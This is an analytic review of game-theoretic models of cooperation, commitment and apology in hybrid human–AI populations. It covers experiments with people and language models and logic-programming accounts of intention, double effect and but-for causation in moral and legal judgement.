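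The comparison has a more basic weakness. In the game, a member who contributes loses 1 if the group misses the threshold. A country that ratifies a treaty is usually not bound by it until it enters into force, so the country loses little if too few others join. If 0 replaces the −1 in the first two rows of the payoff table, contributing does better on average than not contributing at every share of contributors up to about 81%. The basin that leads to nobody contributing disappears, and even imitators should reach the threshold once a few countries have begun to ratify. Requiring a minimum number of ratifications is thus partly a solution to the stag hunt. The original payoffs fit better where early contributors cannot recover their costs, as when a country cuts its emissions before others have agreed to.

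The payoffs should also reflect what happens if the group fails. In Pereira and Santos's stag hunt, a failed group merely gets nothing. Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, instead model contributions as a way to reduce future losses, so the risk of collective failure affects whether people contribute.

### Could a few artificial agents steer a population?

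Pereira and Santos suggest that a small fraction of artificial counterfactual thinkers could "decisively influence" people who learn by imitation. In their simulation, however, all 50 agents used both counterfactual thinking and imitation, so any of them could start contributing without a role model. In a group of five machines that think counterfactually and 45 people who only imitate, only the machines could do so.

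Even if all five machines contributed, they would fall well short of the 17 contributors that imitators need. And when no one else contributes, a counterfactual thinker in this model does so with a probability of only 0.7%, because it correctly expects its contribution to be wasted. An agent that adapts to the people around it can help them once they are close to the critical number, but it will rarely lead them there. Pereira and Santos say their suggestion should be tested in a model with two separate populations.

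Machines that follow a fixed rule do not have this problem. In the same game, 17 agents programmed always to contribute would keep the population at the critical number, however little the people contributed at first. But those agents would make up a third of the population, and the result would hold only if people imitated machines as readily as they imitate each other. Models of hybrid populations, in which people and artificial agents interact, reach different conclusions partly because they differ in whether they assume this.

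### When people copy the machines

*Discriminatory or Samaritan* (Booker, Miranda, Han and colleagues, 2023) compares two kinds of artificial agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. A Samaritan agent cooperates with everyone. A discriminatory agent cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, and it always identifies them correctly. The people in the model learn by imitation.

A Samaritan gives the same benefit to a defector as to a cooperator, so defecting remains more profitable. It helps only because a defector may take it as a role model. In a very large population playing the donation game, solving the equation of Booker and colleagues gives the share of people who cooperate in the long run:

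a / ((1 − a)(e^(βc) − 1))

Here a is the share of Samaritans in the whole population. If the result is 1 or more, everyone cooperates. With c = 1, the formula gives:

| Samaritans | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 100% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 100% | 25% | 0.3% |

Samaritans are very effective when people respond weakly to payoffs (a small β) and almost useless when they respond strongly. Booker and colleagues describe the first situation as a slow-moving society, where people are cautious about changing their behaviour. But a small β also makes people more willing to copy someone who earns less. At β = 0.1, a defector who looks at a Samaritan copies it almost half the time, whereas people in a society that resisted all change would seldom copy anyone, including Samaritans.

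Discriminatory agents change what people earn. A cooperator who meets one gains b − c, while a defector gains nothing. Cooperating becomes the more profitable strategy if

a × b > c

With b = 2 and c = 1, more than half the population would have to be discriminatory agents, though 10% would be enough if the benefit were just over ten times the cost. People can't learn to cooperate by imitating these agents, because each agent acts as the person it meets does. Their effect is therefore small when β is low and large when it is high, the reverse of the Samaritans' effect. Booker and colleagues found the same reversal in simulations with 100 people.

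Samaritans had much the same effect when the researchers put the agents on a square grid or on a network with a few highly connected hubs. However, they placed the machines at random, and note that putting them at the hubs could change the result.

### When people never copy the machines

Hintze and Adami (2024), in *Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents*, also tested machines that always cooperate, but found that they made people no more cooperative. In their simulation, 1,024 players play an ordinary public goods game in groups of five, and artificial agents replace some of each player's four neighbours. Players who earn more leave more copies of their strategy in the next generation. The artificial agents take no part in this process, so no player can copy one.

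That removes the only way Samaritans succeed. They cannot succeed through payoffs either, because extra contributions from machines do not change what a person gets back from contributing. In a group of five, a contribution returns r/5 to the person who makes it, where r is the multiplication factor, so people gain by contributing only if r is at least 5.

The finding that mandatory cooperation does little depends on both assumptions. The table above shows that if people can copy machines, a rule requiring machines to cooperate could change people's behaviour when β is low. The finding also assumes that every contribution is worth the same, however many others contribute, which is not true in games with a threshold. In the six-player stag hunt, if every group included two machines that always contributed, a person whose group had no other contributors would gain 1.75 by contributing, instead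 of losing 1.

In another version of the simulation, each player controlled how often the artificial agents around it cooperated. Players evolved to exploit these agents, making them contribute while withholding their own contributions. *How artificial intelligence can reduce selfish behavior and reshape society*, in The Brighter Side of News, describes this policy as having "backfired". That is too strong, because the agents did not make players less cooperative. Players still began to contribute at the same value of r as they did without artificial agents.

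### Machines that reward cooperation

Only the third policy lowered the value of r at which people began to contribute. Each artificial agent imitated the player whose payoff was being calculated, cooperating if that player cooperated and defecting if it defected. If a share ρ of the four neighbours are machines of this kind, a person who contributes also brings in 4ρ contributions from them. The person's return is r(1 + 4ρ)/5, so contributing pays if

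r ≥ 5 / (1 + 4ρ)

| Neighbours that imitate the player | Factor r needed |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5 |
| 25% | 2.5 |
| 50% | 1.67 |
| 75% | 1.25 |
| 100% | 1 |

Like the discriminatory agents, these machines make a person's earnings depend on that person's own conduct. García and Traulsen argue that mechanisms that use payoffs to align individual interests with group interests should work regardless of how agents learn. This is a reason to expect more from machines that respond to people's behaviour than from Samaritans, whose effect depends on people copying them.

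The size of the effect is less certain, because a machine cannot copy several people at once. Hintze and Adami count only one player's payoff in each game, and every machine in the group copies that player. If each machine in a group of three people and two machines instead copies one of the people at random, a person's contribution brings in only two thirds of a machine's contribution on average, so r must be at least 3. Imitation by machines still helps, but much less than under the formula above, which gives 1.67 for two machines among four neighbours.

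The whole improvement also depends on machine contributions that no person in the model pays for. Hintze and Adami give the example of a self-driving car that lets another driver merge. The other driver loses nothing, but any passenger in the self-driving car loses time. If people had to pay for the contributions their behaviour triggered, each would pay 1 + 4ρ to receive r(1 + 4ρ)/5, and r would again have to be at least 5.

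### Machines that refuse unfair offers

Artificial agents can also change payoffs by refusing to take part. Santos, Pacheco and colleagues (2019), in *Evolution of Collective Fairness in Hybrid Populations of Humans and Agents*, studied an ultimatum game in which a proposal to a group takes effect only if enough members accept it. In an online experiment, people made fairer offers when more members had to accept. The researchers then modelled how such behaviour might evolve and added a few artificial agents that always made high offers and refused low ones. These agents helped fairness persist, even in groups that required few acceptances.

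The decision rule affects how many responders must refuse low offers before a proposer does better by making a high one. Suppose a proposer facing four responders can offer them either half the sum or a tenth of it, and everyone accepts half. A successful low offer leaves the proposer with 0.9 of the sum instead of 0.5, so the high offer is better if the low one succeeds less than 56% of the time. If all four must accept, a single refusal blocks the offer, and the high offer is better once 14% of responders, whether people or machines, refuse low ones. If only one must accept, all four must refuse to block the offer, and the threshold rises to 82%.

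Under the strict rule, a few machines could therefore be enough to make fair offers profitable. Under the lenient rule, they can succeed only if people imitate them or if many people already refuse low offers, so they may be least able to help the people who most need their help.

Refusing an unfair offer also means that the machine's owner loses what the machine was offered. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (Han, Leibo and colleagues, 2026) points out that models of hybrid populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, although many may belong to one company or act for groups with competing interests. A company that owned many negotiating agents might program them to refuse low offers to get better terms for itself. But it would have as much reason to program them to make low offers whenever people were likely to accept.

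## Do people and language models behave as these models predict?

Experiments with people support two of the main predictions. Agreements work better when money backs them, and an apology seems more sincere if the apologiser gives something up to make it. But people also respond to promises that nobody enforces and to their own moral standards, which have no effect in the models of agreement and apology. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, differ so much that no single prediction fits them all, and some apologise and then defect.

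### Do people copy whoever earns more?

Most of the simulations assume that people imitate those who earn more. In 2012 Carlos Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues had 1,229 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours, either on a square grid or on a network with a few highly connected hubs. Cooperation was equally common on both. Players were more likely to cooperate if they and many of their neighbours had just cooperated, and they ignored what their neighbours earned. This is a problem for the prediction that hubs help guilt and cooperation spread, because in the simulations both spread when people imitate high earners.

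David Rand and colleagues found in 2014 that people kept cooperating on a fixed network if the benefit-to-cost ratio was higher than the number of neighbours each person had. The guilt simulations used ratios of 2 and 4 with about four neighbours per agent, so they don't meet this condition.

Arne Traulsen, Dirk Semmann and colleagues measured how people on a grid changed strategy and found that spontaneous changes were more frequent than many models assume. The simplifying assumption that these spontaneous changes, or mutations, are very rare may therefore describe human groups badly.

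Some people hardly adapt to payoffs. Andrew Mao and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas over 20 weekdays. Most players learned to defect a little earlier in each game as the days went by, but about 40% kept cooperating even when this greatly reduced their payoffs, which stopped cooperation from unravelling. Han and colleagues cite the result as evidence that simple artificial agents can stabilise cooperation. But the steadfast cooperators were people, and they made up a far larger share of the group than the "tiny prevalence" of counterfactual thinkers that Pereira and Santos had in mind.

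### Moral standards as well as payoffs

Valerio Capraro and Matjaž Perc argue in *Mathematical foundations of moral preferences* (2021) that concern for payoffs, whether one's own or other people's, cannot by itself explain why people cooperate with strangers they will never meet again. In their view, people also want to do what they think is right. Suppose that cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and that the player values acting rightly at 1.5. That player gains 0.5 overall by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so for them the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

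Capraro and colleagues tested this idea in 2019 by asking people, before they played a game, what they thought was morally right. In four studies with 1,400 participants, the question made people more generous and cooperative, including in later choices and in a different game. In a crowdfunding campaign with 1,800 participants, similar questions raised donations by about 44%. Such questions change neither the payoffs nor whom people can imitate, so a model of payoff-based imitation predicts no effect.

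The evolutionary models could still be right about where moral standards come from. Over many generations, people who felt bound by their agreements may have done better than people who did not. But anyone who defends the models this way can't also use them to predict how people will respond to a new penalty next year, because the standards, once they have evolved, influence behaviour independently of the payoffs.

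### Agreements with and without penalties

In the commitment model, proposers do well only if those who break an agreement owe enough compensation. In 2013 the economists Todd Cherry and David McEvoy tested a similar arrangement in the laboratory, with environmental agreements in mind. Group members could back a promise to contribute with a deposit, which they got back if they kept the promise. Deposits helped groups to cooperate, as the model predicts. They also avoid the difficulty of collecting compensation afterwards, because the player has already paid. Testing the model's more distinctive prediction, that beyond a certain point higher penalties add little, would require an experiment with penalties of many sizes.

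The model predicts behavior less well when promises carry no penalty. In the model, if compensation is zero, fakers accept every agreement and exploit the proposers. Yet Daniel Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis of 45 comparisons found that letting people talk before a social dilemma raised cooperation by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Talking face to face helped more than exchanging written messages. This shows that a group can gain a lot from communication before anyone arranges a penalty. It doesn't show that people treat every promise as binding, because talking can also create goodwill or clear up misunderstandings.

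### Costly and costless apologies

Yohsuke Ohtsubo and Esuka Watanabe found in 2009 that people regarded costly apologies as more sincere than costless ones. Ohtsubo and others later found the same in seven countries, including Chile, Indonesia and the United States. This fits the apology model, in which only a sufficiently costly apology separates honest players from fakes. However, people who consider an apology sincere may still not cooperate with the person who made it.

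In a 2013 experiment by Urs Fischbacher and Verena Utikal, people who had harmed someone could send an apology that cost them nothing, and the victim could then punish them. Those who apologised were punished less when it was unclear whether the harm was intentional, but when it was clearly intentional, apologising led to considerably more punishment than staying silent. Free apologies therefore worked, contrary to the model, but only when the victim could believe the harm was an accident. In the model, partners forgive anyone who pays enough, whether or not the defection was deliberate.

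A 2012 article by Benjamin Ho combines a theory of apologies as signals with a trust game, and predicts that people apologise more in long relationships and early in them. Ho and three colleagues later tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had been late. Some customers received an apology by email, some an apology with a coupon for a future trip, and others nothing. Apologies with a coupon worked best at keeping customers. An apology without a coupon sometimes did worse than no message, especially when the company apologised repeatedly or promised to do better. A company that keeps apologising for late rides resembles the fake committer in the apology model.

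An apology can be more effective than a payment. Johannes Abeler and colleagues reported in 2010 that 45% of dissatisfied eBay customers withdrew a poor rating after an apology, compared with 23% of those offered a few euros. But the seller offered the money in exchange for withdrawing the rating, so customers may have seen it as a bribe. The model cannot represent this difference, because a payment in the model has the same effect whatever the reason for it.

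### How language models play the prisoner's dilemma

In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. Cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Over successive generations, it fell from 50.3% to 1.5% in OpenAI's models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% in Google's, so a result for one model is weak evidence about its successor.

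Language models also do not reliably behave like people. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared models with earlier human data. When partners changed from round to round, people cooperated 28.5% of the time, while several models exceeded 80%. *CoopEval*, by contrast, reports that recent models consistently defected in games played only once. Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*, are more optimistic about the resemblance, but *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* contends that such results do not generalise. The models in that study behaved the same way on a fixed network as in a well-mixed population.

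Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, looked for the strategies behind such figures. They asked each model 50 times what it would do in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of a round. Each player got 3 points if both cooperated and 1 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got 0. All five models usually began by cooperating and always continued after mutual cooperation. After being exploited, four of them always defected, while the fifth, Llama 3.3, cooperated in 13 of 50 trials.

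In a game that never ends, all five strategies were Nash equilibria, meaning that a player whose opponent uses the same strategy cannot earn more by switching to a different one. When the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, only two of the five were still Nash equilibria.

Claude Sonnet 4 played a strategy called Forgiver, which defects once after being exploited and otherwise cooperates. Against Forgiver, a constant defector alternates between scoring 5 and 1, an average of 3, which is what it would get by cooperating. But if the game may stop, the defector averages more because the 5 comes first. When Pal and colleagues raised the chance of stopping to one half, a constant defector would have averaged about 3.67 a round, and Claude Sonnet 4 still played Forgiver.

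Forgiver also won 12 of 15 tournaments among the five models' strategies, but its opponents were mostly cooperative. Adding one sentence to the models' instructions could change how they played. Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defected when told to maximise their own points, while four of the five models always cooperated when told to "be a saint".

In *FAIRGAME*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) present software that runs the same game with different language models, personalities and languages for the instructions, and they found that all three affected the outcome. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) extended the software to public goods games and to prisoner's dilemmas with larger or smaller payoffs. Buscemi, Le and Han (2026) varied payoff size and language to study which strategies the language models adopt. Varying payoff size is useful because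 multiplying every payoff by the same number greater than one has the same effect in the evolutionary models as raising β, but gives a perfectly rational player no reason to change strategy.

Language affects people's moral judgements too. Albert Costa and colleagues found in 2014 that people were more likely to approve of sacrificing one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. For machines, this sensitivity means that a test in English may not predict how an agent will negotiate in Vietnamese or Arabic.

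### Do apologies between language models restore cooperation?

*From Apology to Action*, by Ufeoshi, Han and three colleagues, tests the group's ideas about apology on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3. The researchers told two copies of the same model how a round of the prisoner's dilemma had ended. Each copy decided whether to apologise, wrote a message of up to 30 words and chose a reason from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust. After seeing each other's messages, both chose whether to cooperate in the next round. The experiment covered all four outcomes of the first round and three sets of payoffs, with ten repetitions of each condition. In most trials, the models also received information about an earlier round. In 8,160 trials, apologising did not lower the apologiser's payoff. In another 480, an apologiser could also offer compensation.

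GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised almost every time they had defected and rarely otherwise. Mistral apologised about as often when its partner had exploited it as when it had exploited its partner. Whether Claude apologised depended heavily on earlier rounds. After exploiting its partner, it apologised about 70% of the time if both had apologised in the previous round, but only 23% of the time if only Claude had.

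The next table shows what happened with costless apologies when one copy had defected against a cooperator and then apologised:

| Model | Offender cooperates next | Victim cooperates next |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

GPT-5.5 and Gemini cooperated after apologising, but many of their victims did not forgive them. When both copies had defected, words alone seemed to be enough to restore cooperation in these two models, since both copies then cooperated almost every time. Mistral, by contrast, cooperated less often after mutual defection when it apologised (49% of trials) than when it didn't (94%).

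These figures do not show that the apologies caused the cooperation, because GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after almost every defection, leaving hardly any trials without an apology for comparison. Pal and colleagues' experiment, which had no apologies, offers a rough comparison. In it, exploited models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI always defected in the next round. In the table, exploited models from the same companies cooperated 46% to 76% of the time. This suggests that apologies help, but the models in the table are newer and played for different payoffs, so the difference may have other causes.

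### Does paying help?

In the trials with compensation, an apologiser could take over some of the other's penalty points. After exploiting a cooperator, the four models used this option very differently:

| Model | Offender pays | Average payment | Both cooperate after payment | Both cooperate after words only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | one trial only |
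| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | no trials |

Gemini's results are the best evidence for the apology model. Gemini always cooperated after apologising, whether or not it paid. Its victims cooperated every time it paid, but only 4 times out of 22 when it did not. Claude's results are evidence against the apology model, and Mistral's payments almost never led to mutual cooperation.

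The size of the payments does not explain the failures. In the apology model, a payment must exceed what the offender gained by defecting. Here that gain was 2 penalty points in two payoff sets and 5 in the third. Mistral's average payment was large enough in the first two, yet its victims still defected 29 times out of 30.

Misunderstanding may explain some of the apologies that looked insincere. In this experiment "Option A" meant defection and "Option B" cooperation, and both Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed that the two players cooperate by choosing Option A. In one trial, Claude recommended Option A to avoid mutual losses, gave up two points and then chose A, as did its partner. Claude did what it had said it would do, but it had mixed up the two options. Researchers who study people usually check that participants understand the payoffs before they play. The same check here would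 help separate insincere apologies from confused ones.

The payment also has less effect in this experiment than in the model. The trial ended after the next choice, and the payment did not count towards any later payoff, so paying could not make an apologiser less successful. Strategies also could not spread or die out. The experiment therefore shows whether language models act like honest apologisers, but not whether honest apologisers would prevail in a population of language models.

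### When an AI system apologises to its user

Most research on apologising machines concerns people's trust in them. *AI Apology*, a 2024 review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, finds that apologies can repair trust after an error, but with mixed effects. In one of the early studies it cites, an apology made a robot likeable again but did much less to restore people's opinion of its intelligence. Paul Robinette and colleagues found in 2015 that an apology right after a robot's mistake did little to repair trust, while one given when people next had to decide whether to follow the robot was effective.

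Taewoo Kim and Hayeon Song (2021) found that a humanlike agent regained more trust by blaming itself in an apology, while a machinelike agent regained more by blaming outside causes. The evolutionary models don't predict this difference because the wording of an apology has no effect in them.

A chatbot and its maker usually lose nothing when the chatbot apologizes, so the models imply that users should ignore the apology. Users often respond to it anyway, which is not necessarily good for them. Harland and colleagues warn that too much trust can lead people to rely on a system when they should not. A successful apology makes that more likely if the fault remains. A refund, or a correction that the user can check, would be closer to what makes apologies work in the models.

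### Evolving populations of language models

Some researchers have put language models into evolving populations. Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, used descriptions of personality as genes and had a language model decide how someone with each personality would play. Willis and colleagues asked models to write complete strategies, then turned the strategies into computer programs that competed with each other. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) applies the same method to four newer models and reports that cooperative strategies came to dominate under most conditions.

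*Why Are We Moral?* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the game with a simulated society of hunter-gatherers. Each agent is a language model with a memory. It can gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and reproduce. The prompt assigns it one of four moral types. Selfish agents care only about themselves, kin-focused agents also care about relatives, reciprocal agents care about those who share their concern for others, and universal agents care about everyone. Children always inherit their parents' type.

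In 20 runs under four settings, selfish agents did badly, while reciprocal and universal agents survived most reliably. Which type did best depended on how hard it was to judge other agents' morals. The researchers could make this harder by hiding agents' types, for example, or by allowing only one round of talking before each action instead of two. A payoff table cannot easily represent the effort of judging others. The simulation therefore adds to the group's models of intention recognition, which represent the effort of recognising intentions, if at all, as a number the modeller picks.

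The failure of selfish agents is less informative because the design largely ensures it. Newborn agents are so weak that they usually need food from their parents, and Zhou and colleagues define selfish agents as parents who provide no care after birth. An agent that fed its children but cheated everyone else would count as kin-focused. The simulation also has no mutation, so a type that dies out by bad luck in one of the few runs can't return.

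Language models may also influence cooperation by judging people's conduct. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 models assess more than 40,000 fictitious decisions and then simulated populations that adopted the models' standards. The models agreed that it is good to cooperate with someone of good reputation but disagreed about cooperating with someone of bad reputation. In the simulations, these disagreements could substantially change how much cooperation survived. The outcome in the models of apology also depends on whether a known defector gets another chance.

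### Language models have read about these games

Language models are trained on many books and articles that discuss tit-for-tat, Forgiver and the prisoner's dilemma. A model that plays a well-known strategy may be repeating its training text. Its success would then be weak evidence for the theory, since the strategy came from writing about the theory. *From Apology to Action* is particularly vulnerable to this problem because its instructions name the prisoner's dilemma.

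Pal and colleagues took more care to disguise the game. They called the options L and R, avoided the usual vocabulary and added instructions that the models had probably never seen with this game. They also asked what the models would do given the last two rounds, a case that researchers have studied much less. In that case, the strategies of Gemini and Llama were no longer equilibria, but those of the other three models were. This suggests that some of the good results on the better-known version came from familiarity. But their main experiment used the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, which Axelrod made famous, and a model could recognise the game from these numbers alone.

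How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants to know how its negotiating agent will behave can ignore where the behaviour came from, as long as real negotiations resemble the test. But the origin matters to someone who wants independent support for a theory of how morality evolved. People who have never heard of game theory also learned norms about promises and apologies from their societies, but they didn't learn them from the articles being tested.

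In a cleaner experiment, researchers would present the game as an unfamiliar practical problem with unusual payoffs, check that the language model understands them, and ask it afterwards whether it recognised the game. They would include lookalike games in which the textbook answer is wrong. They would also decide at random who apologises and how much they pay, rather than leaving this to the models, and have the same agents play many real rounds against different models. This design could test a precise prediction of the apology model that few texts spell out. Victims should start to forgive once the payment exceeds what the offender gained by defecting, and this threshold should move when the payoffs change.

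## How can one agent's judgement of blame and intention be written as a program?

Pereira and Saptawijaya use logic programs to model how an agent judges why someone else acted, which agents in the population models never do. Those agents copy a strategy or work out what another move would have earned. The logic programs distinguish a death used as a means from a death that was a side effect by checking whether the agent would have reached its goal without the death. Courts ask a similar question when they decide whether an act caused a harm: would the harm have happened without the act? Both questions become difficult when there is more than one sufficient cause.

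### Rules, explanations and constraints

Each rule in a logic program has a conclusion to the left of an arrow and conditions to the right, and the conclusion is true if all the conditions are. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals, Logic Programming and Agent Morality*, give the example of a city library:

library closed ← weekend

library closed ← weekday, librarians absent

librarians absent ← strike

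A program can also use such rules to work backwards from an observation to assumptions that would explain it, which is called abduction. If someone finds the library closed, the program returns two explanations. Either it is the weekend, or it is a weekday and the librarians are on strike. Adding a rule that librarians are absent during renovations gives a third explanation, that the library is being renovated on a weekday. An integrity constraint is a rule that forbids a combination of assumptions. If the city allows renovations only at weekends, a constraint against weekday renovations removes the third explanation.

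Abduction can also select actions. The programmer lists the possible actions as assumptions, and the program finds the ones that satisfy the constraints. Pereira and Saptawijaya did this for six versions of the trolley problem in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic*. In the bystander case, Hank can divert the trolley onto a side track where a man is standing, or watch it kill five people. In the footbridge case, Ian can save the five only by pushing a man in front of the trolley. A constraint excludes any action that involves intentional killing, and a preference rule then picks the remaining action with the fewest deaths. The program therefore has Hank divert the trolley and Ian watch. When the researchers added a heavy rock to the footbridge, the program selected pushing the rock.

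These verdicts matched public opinion, but the programmer decides in advance which killings are intentional. In the footbridge program, a killing counts as intentional if a person stops the trolley, and as unintentional if an object does. The program therefore applies the distinction between means and side effect without deriving it. Pereira and Saptawijaya later used counterfactuals to derive it from the causal rules.

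### Evaluating a counterfactual in three steps

Knowing the rule that lightning starts fires isn't enough to work out what would have happened without the lightning, since something else might have started the fire. To evaluate such counterfactuals, Pereira and Saptawijaya adapt a method by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Their version gives a yes or no instead of the probability that a counterfactual is true, because people rarely calculate probabilities when they make moral judgements.

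In one example, a storm brings lightning, and either lightning or a barbecue can set a dry forest on fire. Someone who has seen both lightning and a fire asks whether the forest would have burned without the lightning.

1. Explain what happened. The observations fit a storm without a barbecue, or a storm with one. Pereira and Saptawijaya choose the first explanation, which assumes less.
2. Change the event. The program switches the lightning off but keeps the storm, whose wind still blows dry leaves to the ground.
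3. Recompute the outcome. With neither lightning nor a barbecue, there is no fire.

The fire would therefore not have started without the lightning. Under the other explanation, the barbecue would have started it anyway, so the answer depends on which explanation the program adopts in the first step. Pereira and Saptawijaya note that a program could instead evaluate the counterfactual under every explanation of the evidence. A criminal court would need something close to this, because a plausible alternative cause can raise a reasonable doubt.

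### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

The doctrine of double effect goes back to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence. It permits some acts that cause harm as a side effect of achieving a good end, but forbids using harm as a means to that end. Pereira and Saptawijaya's program applies this distinction by checking whether the agent would still have reached its goal if the harm had not occurred. If not, the harm was a means, and the program classifies the act as impermissible.

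Philosophers often illustrate the doctrine with two bombers. A terror bomber kills civilians to frighten the enemy into ending a war. A tactical bomber destroys a military target, knowing that the same number of civilians nearby will die. Pereira and Saptawijaya, in *Counterfactuals in Critical Thinking, with Application to Morality*, write the two cases in essentially this way:

| Terror bombing | Tactical bombing |
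|---|---|
| war ends ← enemy terrorised | war ends ← military target hit |
| enemy terrorised ← civilians killed | military target hit ← bombing |
| civilians killed ← civilian target hit | civilians killed ← bombing |
| civilian target hit ← bombing | |

Now suppose that the bombing had killed no civilians. In the first program, nothing terrorises the enemy and the war continues. In the second, the war still ends, because no rule makes its end depend on the deaths. The same method separates the two trolley cases:

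| Case | Rules | If the trolley had not hit the man | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bystander | five saved ← trolley diverted; man hit ← trolley diverted | The five survive | Permissible |
| Footbridge | five saved ← man hit; man hit ← man pushed | The five die | Impermissible |

The verdict can also depend on what the agent knew. Saptawijaya and Pereira's *From Logic Programming to Machine Ethics* describes an agent who diverts a trolley in fog. The side track looks straight but loops back towards the five people, so the trolley stops only because it hits a man standing there. Given what the agent knew, hitting the man was a side effect and diverting the trolley was permissible. When the fog lifts and the agent adds the loop to its program, the same act becomes impermissible, but the agent can defend its decision by citing what it knew at the time. A court would need the defendant's beliefs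 to judge intention and the actual layout of the track to judge what caused the death.

### Is a necessary harm an intended one?

Pereira and Saptawijaya say they are not trying to defend the doctrine or resolve the dilemmas. Even so, their question does not always identify what an agent intended.

The programmer has to decide how finely to describe the harm, and that decision can change the verdict. In the bombing programs the harm is that civilians die, but in the trolley programs it is that the trolley hits a man. If the footbridge program used the man's death as the harm instead, pushing him would be permissible. His death would be a side effect, since he would also have stopped the trolley if he had been hit and survived. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett raised this problem about the terror bomber, who only needs the enemy to believe, until the war is over, that the civilians are dead.

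The question also leaves out the size of the harm. Suppose someone blows up an aircraft in flight to collect the insurance on its cargo. The passengers' deaths contribute nothing to the payout, so the program would classify them as a side effect and the bombing as permissible. The doctrine condemns the bombing because it requires a good end that outweighs the harm. The earlier trolley programs compared the number of deaths, and the counterfactual version needs a similar comparison.

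Criminal law would convict this bomber without weighing anything. Since the House of Lords decided *R v Woollin* in 1998, an English jury may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain to result from the act and the defendant knew this. The law of murder therefore covers people who merely knew the harm would happen, while the program identifies only people who needed it for their purpose.

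### The loop case and the doctrine of triple effect

Now suppose the agent knows that the side track loops back and that the man standing on it is heavy enough to stop the trolley. If the trolley did not hit him, the five would die, so the doctrine of double effect forbids diverting the trolley. Most moral philosophers nevertheless find diverting it permissible, according to an article by Michael Otsuka that Pereira and Saptawijaya cite.

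The philosopher Frances Kamm proposed the doctrine of triple effect to explain why. It distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because the harm will occur. The agent diverts the trolley to get it away from the five. This creates a new problem, since the trolley would come round again towards them, but the man on the track would stop it. In Kamm's view, the agent acts because the trolley will hit the man, but not in order to hit him.

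Pereira and Saptawijaya represent this with a second counterfactual: if nobody had pushed the man, would the trolley still have hit him? In the loop case it would have, because he was already on the side track, so the program permits the diversion. In a variant called Loop-Push, the side track is empty and the agent pushes a man onto it. Without the push, the trolley would not have hit him, so the program forbids the act.

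These verdicts agree with Kamm's, but the program reaches them by checking who put the victim on the track. Kamm's distinction concerns the agent's reasons. The program would still permit the diversion if the agent hated the man and diverted the trolley in order to kill him.

Another of Saptawijaya and Pereira's examples shows the gap more clearly. An agent pushes a heavy cart onto the looping track to stop the trolley, unaware that there is a man inside. The program calculates that the trolley would have hit the man even if nobody had pushed *him*, since pushing the cart was enough, and the agent can use this to justify the act. But the calculation does not use the agent's ignorance, so it would equally excuse someone who knew about the man, whereas a court would not accept the defence that the accused had pushed only the cart.

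Public opinion doesn't settle which doctrine is better. Pereira and Saptawijaya first listed the loop case among the cases people judge impermissible, in line with double effect. They later cited a survey in which 56% of respondents found it permissible, in line with triple effect. With opinion so evenly divided, matching the majority is weak support for either program.

### The but-for test

English and American courts usually ask whether the harm would have occurred but for the defendant's act. Pereira's group illustrates this with an example from Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's *The Book of Why* (2018). Joe blocks a building's fire exit with furniture, a fire breaks out, and Judy dies because she cannot reach the exit. Joe did not start the fire, but Judy would have escaped if he had not put the furniture there, so he is legally responsible. In the notation used above:

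Judy dies ← fire, exit blocked

exit blocked ← Joe leaves furniture there

The program can evaluate this counterfactual in the same three steps as before. It applies the but-for test by removing the act and checking whether the harm still occurs, whereas it tests whether a harm was a means by removing the harm and checking whether the goal is still achieved. The program classifies the tactical bomber's act as permissible, but the bomber still caused the civilians' deaths, since they would have lived but for the bombing.

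The but-for test identifies many causes. Judy would also have lived if there had been no fire, or perhaps if the architect had designed a second exit. Courts exclude some of these causes with a further requirement called proximate cause, which is less clearly defined. In *R v Blaue* (1975), a man stabbed a woman who then refused a blood transfusion on religious grounds and died. She would have lived if he had not stabbed her, or if she had accepted the transfusion. The Court of Appeal held the attacker responsible, on the principle that attackers must take their victims as they find them. A programmer could add that principle as a rule but could not derive it from the causal rules.

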